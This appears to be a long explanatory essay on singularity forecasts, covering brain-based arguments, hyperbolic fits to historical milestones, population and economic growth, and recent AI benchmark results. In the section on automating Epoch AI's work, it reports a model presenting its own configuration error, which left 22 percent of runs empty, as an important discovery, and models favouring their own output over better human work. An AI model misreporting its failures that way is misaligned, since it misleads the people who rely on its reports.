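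Allen and Greaves based their argument mainly on what they called the complexity brake. They argued that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated they find it, so understanding of the brain doesn't accelerate as chips do. It advances irregularly, through unexpected discoveries such as the brain's ability to rewire itself. Scanning a brain wouldn't solve the problem, because people can't build a working copy without knowing how each part behaves. Similarly, they said, nobody could simulate a bird's flight from a diagram of its anatomy alone. They expected the complexity brake to slow AI research too.

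Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was mocking, since Allen cited only an essay from 2001 and ignored the book's arguments. Kurzweil had long held that the brain's basic design is much simpler than the finished organ. In *One Half an Argument*, he put the genetic information behind that design at about 23 million bytes, less than a copy of Microsoft Word. The finished brain's wiring contains about a million times more information than the genome, because the genome specifies processes that begin with much randomness and organise themselves through experience.

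This is a good answer to the claim that engineers must understand every circuit separately, but it is little help in estimating how long the work will take, since a short program can be very hard to find. The complexity brake has a similar weakness. As AI Impacts pointed out, Allen and Greaves described progress as slow and the remaining distance as long without measuring either, so readers could not tell whether 2045 was too soon.

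### Software from training

Since 2011, engineers have obtained much of the missing software by building and training large artificial neural networks, a method that neither side had described well. In training, they adjust billions of numbers little by little until the network gives better answers. They did this without scanning a brain or working out a detailed theory of how it works. As Carlsmith put it, training turns computation and data into software that people would not otherwise know how to write.

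Training avoids much of the complexity brake, because engineers need to understand the learning procedure but not everything the network learns. It resembles the third route, building an equivalent from scratch, except that engineers don't design most of what they build. Engineers built aeroplanes without simulating birds, though Allen and Greaves were right that nobody could simulate a bird from its anatomy. Their forecast for 2045 could still prove correct, but the reason they gave for it is now much weaker.

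In 1998, Bostrom argued that the brain probably uses only a few learning rules. He cited experiments that rerouted newborn ferrets' visual nerves to the hearing part of the brain, which then became sensitive to visual features. If one part of the cortex can learn to do what another part normally does, evolution can't have wired in every skill separately. Bostrom expected neuroscientists to supply the learning rules, perhaps by 2012. Today's leading language models all learn by backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial networks, but Bostrom thought it didn't "scale well" beyond a few thousand neurons.

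Running a finished program a million times faster only produces the same results sooner. But if engineers now use the extra computing power for training, they get a different and usually more capable program. Hardware therefore matters more than McCarthy believed, though not in the way Moravec's and Kurzweil's charts implied.

#### Speed and total work

The futurists' charts show operations per second, whereas companies measure AI training by the total number of operations. A machine that performs 10^15 operations a second, Carlsmith's best guess for a brain, would take about 3,200 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Companies finish such runs in months by using thousands of chips at once.

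A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 10^24 in its first thirty years, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes about a hundred times as much computation. If the brain performs 10^17 operations a second, the two are about equal. This comparison leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before birth, but it still shows why a computer fast enough to run a humanlike mind might be far too slow to train one. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go from about 5 million games. A person would have to play nearly 200 games a day for seventy years to match that.

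Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times more powerful than the computers inside the robots, and then to copy the results into every machine they sold. But the dates he predicted, like Kurzweil's, were for computers that could run a mind, and he did not work out when anyone could afford to train one.

#### Algorithms against hardware

Better algorithms make both kinds of forecast harder. If an ability takes 10^26 training operations this year and better methods cut the requirement by two-thirds every year, the same ability will take about 10^25 operations in two years, even if chips don't improve.

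Such savings would undermine the original argument's method, though not its conclusion. If capabilities can rise quickly while training runs stay below a fixed size, the year when hardware matches the brain has no special importance. Machines could reach human level before that year if their algorithms were more efficient than the brain's, or long after it if nobody found good enough algorithms.

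The objection also fails. Allen and Greaves, like Chalmers, correctly identified software as the bottleneck, but they were wrong to expect it to remain one.

Hardware still matters, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Some of the progress credited to algorithms therefore depends on chips too. To predict a date from these trends, forecasters must now estimate how fast algorithms will improve, and they have no century-long chart of that like Kurzweil's for hardware.

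## Long-run patterns in history as evidence

Some futurists argue that the progress of computers is part of a much older acceleration in history. Life took billions of years to produce animals, apes took millions to become human, and people took only about five centuries to get from the printing press to the internet. If the gaps between great changes keep shrinking like this, they approach zero at some date, and most attempts to calculate that date have put it within a few decades of the present.

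Fisher and Severini describe how Kurzweil extended his law of accelerating returns back to the beginning of the universe, placing the first chemical structures, life, brains, technology and the singularity on one curve. An argument of this kind doesn't need an estimate of the brain's computing power.

### Shrinking ages

Henry Adams based his law of acceleration on coal at first, and in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909) he used it to calculate when human thought would reach its limit. He supposed that each phase of thought lasts the square root of the number of years in the phase before it. He dated the "mechanical" phase from 1600 to 1900, so the next phase would last √300, or about 17 years, and the one after that √17, or about 4, bringing thought to its limit in 1921. Adams added that the mechanical phase might last until 2000, which would move the limit to about 2025. Korotayev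 (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, points out that this later date is close to those that later writers have calculated.

The closeness is a coincidence, because Adams's rule depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60. Someone who counted in months would therefore expect the next phase to last 5 years instead of 17.

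The American astronomer Carl Sagan made acceleration easier to picture by compressing the history of the universe into a single calendar year in *The Dragons of Eden* (1977). With the current estimate of the universe's age, 13.8 billion years, each day represents 38 million years and each second about 440. Life on Earth appears in the middle of September, and the first dinosaurs arrive on Christmas Day. Farming begins 25 seconds before midnight on 31 December, and the Industrial Revolution begins about half a second before midnight.

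According to Chou's notes, Smart used this calendar in his 2003 talk as an example of a J-shaped curve. But the calendar only changes the scale of time. The last minute looks crowded partly because people care more about farming and printing than about events billions of years ago. In Smart's own version of the calendar, the curve was U-shaped, because the universe also changed extremely fast just after the Big Bang.

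The American astrophysicist Eric Chaisson looked for something to measure. In *Cosmic Evolution* (2001) he calculated how much energy flows through each gram of a system every second. A human brain weighs about 1,400 grams and runs on 20 watts, or 200 million ergs a second, which comes to roughly 140,000 ergs per second per gram. Smart showed his audience these figures:

| System | Ergs per second per gram |
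|---|---|
| Galaxies | 0.5 |
| Stars | 2 |
| Early planets | 75 |
| Plants | 900 |
| Animals | 20,000 |
| Human brains | 150,000 |
| Human culture | 500,000 |
| Jet engines | 10^8 |
| Pentium chips | 10^11 |

The order roughly matches the order in which these things appeared, and although the ranking doesn't require anyone to decide which historical events were important, it does require a choice of what to weigh. The figure for the Pentium, an Intel processor of the 1990s, is 10,000 watts per gram. A chip that used 30 watts would have to weigh 3 milligrams to reach that figure, so the calculation must leave out nearly all of the chip. A 10-kilogram desktop computer that uses 100 watts has a figure of 0.01 watts per gram (100,000 ergs per second per gram), which is less than a brain's.

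Energy flow per unit of mass is also a poor guide to intelligence. By this measure, a 1,500-watt hair dryer weighing half a kilogram scores about 200 times as high as a brain. If engineers halve the power a chip needs for the same work, its score falls by half, although Smart regards such efficiency as the essence of progress.

Smart's own series of ages has a different problem because its regular spacing makes it run out in the middle of this century, whatever happens in the world. He divided the time since 1390 into cycles, each exactly ten years shorter than the last, from a 110-year "final pre-scientific revolution" to a 10-year cycle that ends in 2050. One more decade of "autonomy revolutions" leads to the singularity in about 2060. Real turning points would hardly fall at such regular intervals, so Smart, who himself called the scheme a caricature, must have chosen and dated them to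 fit.

### Lists of milestones

In 2002 Modis tried to reduce the element of choice by combining timelines from sources such as the American Museum of Natural History, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Sagan into a single list of "canonical milestones". Kurzweil later used the list, and his version has 27 entries, from the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

Korotayev, a Russian historian, tested which curve fits the list. For each milestone he took the number of years until the next one and divided 1 by it, which gives a rate of change in milestones per year. The best fit was a hyperbola:

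r(t) = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Here t is the year and r is the rate. Under the formula, each milestone arrives when about half the time between the previous milestone and 2029 has passed. Much of Modis's list looks like this. It has milestones at 4 billion, 2 billion and 1 billion years ago, then at 430 million and 210 million. Near the end, they come 225, 100 and 50 years before 2000.

The hyperbola accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation in the rates (measured on a logarithmic scale), while an exponential curve accounts for only 28 percent. Kurzweil had always called the pattern exponential. Korotayev was surprised that Kurzweil had missed the hyperbola, since Kurzweil's own book contains a drawing of one a few pages later.

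Korotayev then did the same with a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled without knowing about Modis's work. Panov had used mostly Russian scholarship and shared no sources with Modis. The fitted date was 2027, and the rest of the formula was nearly identical.

#### Hindsight

The usual objection to these patterns is that people remember recent events in more detail. Panov's list has nothing between the origin of life 4 billion years ago and the oxygen crisis 1.5 billion years ago, and he says that period passed without any great shocks. A biologist might object that microbes developed photosynthesis during that time. Panov also counts the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991 as a transition of the same rank as the oxygen crisis, though later historians may disagree.

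Kurzweil's defence was that other people had compiled the timelines. This is a good answer to the suspicion that he picked events to suit his theory, and Panov's separate list strengthens it. But everyone involved was writing at about the same time, so they would have had the same reason to give more space to the recent past. The two lists disagree about much of what happened between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, which Korotayev takes as proof of their independence. But the disagreement can also weaken the evidence, because if different events produce the same curve, the curve may come from the way people make such lists.

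Modis also grouped neighbouring events into single milestones. One covers the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik, and another covers Greek democracy and the Buddha. Someone who groups events that seem close together will tend to combine those within decades of each other in the twentieth century and those within tens of millions of years of each other in the age of the dinosaurs. This alone produces milestones at steadily shrinking intervals.

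#### A plot that flatters the fit

Korotayev's graphs use logarithmic scales on both axes, so each step multiplies the value by ten and a hyperbola appears as a straight line. The rates span about eight powers of ten, so an error by a factor of two moves a point by only about 4 percent of the distance between the slowest and fastest rates.

The arithmetic also helps produce the pattern. The gap after a past milestone can't be longer than the time from that milestone to the present, so only old milestones can have long gaps after them. If 27 dates were placed at random on a logarithmic timeline of the same length, a hyperbola would typically account for about 97 percent of the variation. It fits the real lists better than that, so their dates are more evenly spaced on that scale than chance would make them, but grouping neighbouring events would also make the spacing more even.

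The fitted date depends almost entirely on the last few milestones, whose importance is hardest to judge. Earlier milestones have little effect because moving the date from 2029 to 2049 changes its distance from the invention of agriculture by only 0.2 percent, and its distance from the dinosaurs by practically nothing.

If the formula still holds, milestones comparable to the internet should have occurred in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, with two more due by the middle of 2028. This is almost impossible to test because no rule determines which events count as milestones. An enthusiast could choose deep learning for 2012, mRNA vaccines for 2020 and advances in AI for the other two dates, while a sceptic could say that nothing qualifies for any of them.

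Korotayev also had doubts about how Modis and Panov chose and dated their milestones. He takes the curve seriously because it fits both lists closely, but he doesn't expect a burst of technological change in 2029. He thinks the date marks a turning point after which change slows, and that the slowdown began several decades ago. Other calculations put the turning point earlier. Panov's method gave 2004, Modis placed the fastest change around 2000, and the Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko arrived at 1981. Korotayev bases his view partly on the history of world population, which followed the same kind of curve and then stopped following it.

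### The doomsday forecast of 1960

Population figures avoid the problem of hindsight because compiling them doesn't require anyone to judge which events were important. In November 1960 the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" by Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They had collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958.

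They started from the standard equation for growth, where N is the number of people and a is the birth rate minus the death rate:

dN/dt = a · N

If a is constant, the population grows exponentially. For fruit flies in a milk bottle, a falls as the bottle fills up, and growth follows an S-curve. Von Foerster and his students argued that human beings are different because they can communicate. More people can form bigger and more effective coalitions against nature, so a should rise with the population:

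a = a₀ · N^(1/k)

Putting this into the first equation and solving it gives a hyperbola:

N(t) = K / (T − t)^k

The best fit to the data had T = 2026.87, K = 1.79 × 10^11 and k = 0.99. The typical error was about 7 percent.

Since k is almost exactly 1, setting k = 1 shows why the formula reaches infinity. The growth equation becomes dN/dt = N²/K, which means that 1/N, one person's equal share of the Earth, falls by the same amount every year. The share therefore reaches zero on a definite date, when N becomes infinite. In exponential growth, the share falls by a fixed percentage each year and never reaches zero.

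The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. His margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was clearly a joke. It is harder to tell how serious the rest of the paper is. It expresses certainty that technology will keep everyone fed, and says that our great-great-grandchildren will instead be "squeezed to death". TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported the calculation as scholarly and earnest. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and found an earlier draft in which people choked to death. He also found that von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, wrote a withering reply to one critical letter before learning that the letter was also a joke.

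#### The forecast and the real population

Researchers held a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna on the predicted day, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026). The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
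| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |
| 12 November 2026 | 62,000 | 8.3 |

The last figure from the formula would leave each person about two square metres of land.

For more than thirty years the population forecast looked too low. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) quotes MacEachern's judgement that the formula did better than most demographers in the 1970s and 1980s.

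Yet growth had begun to depart from the pattern long before. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told *Popular Science* that the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, just after the paper came out. It was then a little over 2 percent a year, whereas the formula required only about 1.6 percent, so the population moved further above the curve. After that, the actual rate fell while the required rate rose. The two were equal in the mid-1970s, at nearly 2 percent, but the population stayed above the curve for another twenty years. By 2025 the formula required growth of more than 50 percent a year, and the actual rate was below 1 percent.

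Total population matched the forecast for three decades, even though the forecast's central assumption, that larger and better-connected populations grow faster, had already failed. Cooperation did reduce deaths, as von Foerster expected. But couples chose to have smaller families when they could count on their children surviving and when women had more schooling and access to contraception. Demographers call this change the demographic transition.

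The paper had proposed a solution, a control mechanism called a "peoplo-stat" that would reduce the average family to just over two children. No one built it, but according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*, women now have about 2.2 children on average, down from four in the mid-1970s. The population is still growing because large generations are reaching childbearing age and people live longer. The United Nations expects it to peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

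#### How well the past fitted

The hyperbola may never have described most of history. For the year 1, the formula gives 95 million people, whereas modern estimates range from about 170 million to 300 million or more. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko used current data going back to 10,000 BCE and found that early growth was exponential, doubling roughly every 2,100 years, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. His fitted hyperbola goes to infinity in 2030.

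The data did not firmly fix the date either. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets visitors adjust the formula, and its author points out that a doomsday in about 2100 also fits reasonably well if k is 1.17.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) summarises the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse's view that von Foerster deliberately chose an equation that had to end in infinity, then used the data only to find out when. The same is true of the milestone curves. Any quantity that has grown faster and faster will give a date if someone fits a hyperbola to it. Since no real quantity becomes infinite, the date is only the latest by which the pattern must break. Population growth began to depart from the pattern about sixty years before the predicted date.

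### Economic growth

The economic version of the argument is based on economic output instead of population. Economists who defend it argue that more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food and goods, and these support more people. Each round of this loop makes the next one faster.

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson found a different pattern in the same history, with world output passing through three modes of exponential growth and changing suddenly between them. While people lived by hunting, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming cut this to about 900 years, and industry to about 15. He observed that each mode had made the economy a few hundred times larger, and concluded that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

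Hanson estimates the size of the next jump in economic growth from the last two. Farming made growth about 280 times faster, and industry made it 60 times faster again. A similar change now would reduce the economy's doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Growth would be extremely fast but still exponential, so output would not become infinite in a finite time. The forecast rests on only two transitions, and Hanson presented it with suitable caution.

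David Roodman of Open Philanthropy preferred a smooth curve. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he fitted a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Without its random shocks, the model is:

dY/dt = s · Y^(1 + B)

In Roodman's model, the economy's growth rate is proportional to output raised to a constant power, B. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is greater than zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, so every doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 percent. Because he included random shocks, the model gives a range of dates instead of a single one, with a median of 2047.

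Recent growth has been too slow to fit a projected infinity in 2047. In the version without shocks, the time left until infinity is 1/(B · g), where g is the current growth rate. To reach infinity in 2047, the world economy would have needed to be growing at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. Real growth was about 3 percent, which would put the date near 2080 even if acceleration resumed at once. Korotayev notes that earlier fits to world output had projected an infinity in 2005, which did not occur.

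Roodman did not expect infinite output, but he treated the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than economists usually assume and could explode or collapse. When he added natural resources that growth could use up, the model could produce a boom followed by a crash.

#### Garfinkel's criticism

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that figures for the period before about 1500 are too unreliable to show whether growth was speeding up smoothly. Many of them are little more than guesses. Economists usually estimate ancient output by multiplying a guess about population by a guess about income per person, so the output series largely repeats the population series and can't serve as independent evidence.

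Without the early figures, the data cover only a few centuries, in which growth sped up enormously. A hyperbola fits those centuries, but so does a single Industrial Revolution that spread slowly. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. If growth has always reinforced itself, we should expect it to speed up again. If it sped up because of a few rare inventions, the next acceleration will require another invention of that importance, and we can't predict well from history when that will come. Yakovenko's finding that population growth became hyperbolic only around 1700 gives Garfinkel's doubts some support.

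A defender can answer that the loop between people and ideas is plausible even if the ancient data are poor, and that something must explain why growth is so much faster now than in the Bronze Age. In *1960*, the American writer Scott Alexander (2019) accepts the loop but argues that it stopped when people in richer countries began having fewer children, because extra wealth no longer produced a matching increase in the number of people who could have ideas. Industrial machinery made up for part of the loss, but it could not do research. He therefore concludes that the singularity was cancelled in about 1960.

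Alexander also suggests how accelerating growth could return. If AI systems can do research, a company can turn money directly into researchers by buying more computers, without waiting twenty years for children to grow up. Wealth would then produce ideas that create more wealth, as it did when the population was growing. This is a better argument than any date fitted to past growth, because it identifies what would have to change for growth to accelerate again. But it depends on how much of a researcher's work AI can do and on whether new ideas get harder to find faster than AI researchers multiply, and records of past population and output can't settle either question.

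## What current AI systems can and cannot do

People can now measure how much of a researcher's work AI can do. When Good, Vinge and Kurzweil made their forecasts, no machine was general enough to take the same tests as a person, so they had to argue from hardware and history. Today's language models attempt exams, freelance jobs and unsolved problems in mathematics, and researchers can compare the results with people's. These comparisons are the most direct evidence on whether machines are overtaking people, though each score applies only to the tasks and conditions of the test.

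### Time horizons

Within a few years, the best AI systems get nearly everything right on most benchmarks. Researchers then write harder benchmarks, whose scores can't be compared with the old scores. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wanted to measure weak and strong systems on the same scale, so it rated tasks by how long they take a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. From the results, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, p, from the human time, t. In simplified form, the curve is:

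p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50 percent time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h. The number b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon, the task length at which p is 0.8, is h divided by 4^(1/b). If b is 1, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours has an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours and a 20 percent chance of completing a 64-hour task.

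A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent can work, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks rather than being even on each one. When GPT-5 attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third.

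METR (2026) revised its estimates in January using a larger set of 228 tasks. The figure for GPT-2, an early language model, comes from *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, in the newsletter Second Thoughts.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
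| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |

The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. It doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024. METR tried several curves on the data up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It saw no slowdown that would suggest an S-curve, though early data can't rule one out. The shrinking doubling times look like faster-than-exponential growth, but the choice of tasks has a large effect on them. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 mainly because the tasks changed.

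METR then began to run out of hard tasks. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The revised set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. The technology writer Ramez Naam gives Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon as 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He also cites Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who extrapolated from a capability index to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

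A tenfold increase in task length adds more difficulty at some points on this scale than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which may account for some of the rapid progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But in the nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when models had reached the range where difficulty rises faster, the horizon still grew from one hour to more than five, doubling every 3.7 months.

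### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability by finding the values that best fit all the scores together. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still get comparable scores if enough other models were tested on the benchmarks of both. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied the record within days.

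The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, almost exactly METR's 131 days. The match is weak confirmation because the rule comes from the same models that METR measured.

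Neither scale can show how much better one model is than another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that this would require a scale like Celsius, on which every degree is the same size, and that no measure of AI capability works that way. A claim that AI is "twice as capable" as last year therefore has no clear meaning. The charts do show that newer systems are better and that improvement has not stopped.

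### Knowledge and mathematics

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) was designed to be one of the hardest tests of academic knowledge and reasoning, with questions from many disciplines. The best model at the time scored 8 percent on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2 percent for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 could use tools, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but tools alone don't explain a rise of that size.

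Unsolved problems in mathematics are a stronger test of a model than exam questions, because it may have seen some of the exam answers in training. In May 2026, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which Understanding AI describes as the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that Claude tried and failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but improved a known result about how often the hypothesis holds.

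In September, Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* described OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and was only the second Millennium Prize problem to be solved. In October the company released 706 significant results at once, and in November Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

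These results show that AI systems can find proofs that had defeated the best specialists for generations, but it is still unclear how much mathematicians will learn from those proofs. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI and noted that no human yet fully understands it. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of code to 76,000, which should make it easier to study.

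In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) argues that proving theorems is not the creative core of mathematics. In the nineteenth century, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, with a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra, while mathematicians largely forgot Abel's original proof. Klainerman thinks AI's work so far has been more like Abel's than Galois's. He wrote after OpenAI's October release and before the Riemann proof.

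In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that an earlier OpenAI proof, of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, combined many ideas that people had already toyed with. At first glance, he thought the full proof was "completely different". If it does contain new concepts, Klainerman's distinction will be much harder to defend, but mathematicians will need time to find out.

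### Persuasion and forecasting

Machines have also overtaken skilled people at persuasion, one part of interpersonal skill. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show that people acted on what they heard and didn't just tell a researcher that they had changed their minds.

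Persuading a stranger is a short task with a clear measure of success. A good manager or diplomat has to keep people's trust for years, even after disappointing them, and a single conversation can't test that ability.

Forecasting tests judgement about the world, and nobody can look up the answers in advance. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before.

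The team comparison also offers small-scale evidence about collective intelligence, because the machines matched the combined judgement of ten experts. People still wrote the questions, so the contest does not measure the separate skill of deciding which events are worth forecasting.

### Long jobs without supervision

Exams and contests test separate pieces of work, while the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gives AI agents complete projects that freelancers had already done for pay. An agent succeeds only if its work is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent in 2025 succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model.

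This is one of the fastest rises on any measure of practical work, though the best agent still fails on more than half of the projects. The same results show that a general index can be a poor guide to performance on particular jobs. GPT-6 Astra scored only five points below Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it completed about 21 percent of the freelance projects, roughly half as many as Fable 5.2.

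Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Staff graded the output by the standard they expect of one another. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October the two leading models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Every piece of the models' work would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it.

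Some of the mistakes were elementary for a researcher. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of its test runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's house style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. However, it usually made basic charts correctly on the first try, so Epoch AI had dropped that task from the test, and its staff now partly automate it.

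A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the full standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work. This preference is a serious obstacle to working alone, because an agent that can't recognise better work has no basis for improving its own.

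#### Controlling robots

Physical work was long the clearest weakness of language models. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had several of them control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A simulation leaves out worn joints and slippery floors, so success rates in a real building would probably be lower.

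Anthropic has shown Fable 5.2 controlling physical robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. According to the company's announcement, quoted by thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the model also controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than most AI systems designed for robotics. This is some evidence against the view of Kelly and Szabo, who expected general-purpose systems to lose to specialized ones.

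### Tidy tests and messy work

Critics of benchmarks object that test writers choose tasks that are easy to specify and check. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, and the agent never has to negotiate with a colleague. METR rated most of its original tasks for messiness on a scale from 0 to 16. According to Second Thoughts, the average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

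The choice of test tasks matters because companies train models heavily on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, so models may improve fastest at the things that are easiest to measure. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when a person judges their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it.

Naam compared the benchmarks with figures from inside AI companies. He found that AI could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80 percent success. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as high, respectively. He concluded that such charts badly overstate both what AI can do at work and how fast it is improving.

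The first part of that conclusion is convincing, but the second is less certain. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would lag the benchmark by less than two years if it followed METR's trend. Naam believes real work is falling further behind, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

Success rates on longer jobs look better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents completed real research tasks on their own:

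| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could handle at that level of reliability therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is compatible with METR's trend. According to iXBT, OpenAI warned that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, which may explain some of the rise.

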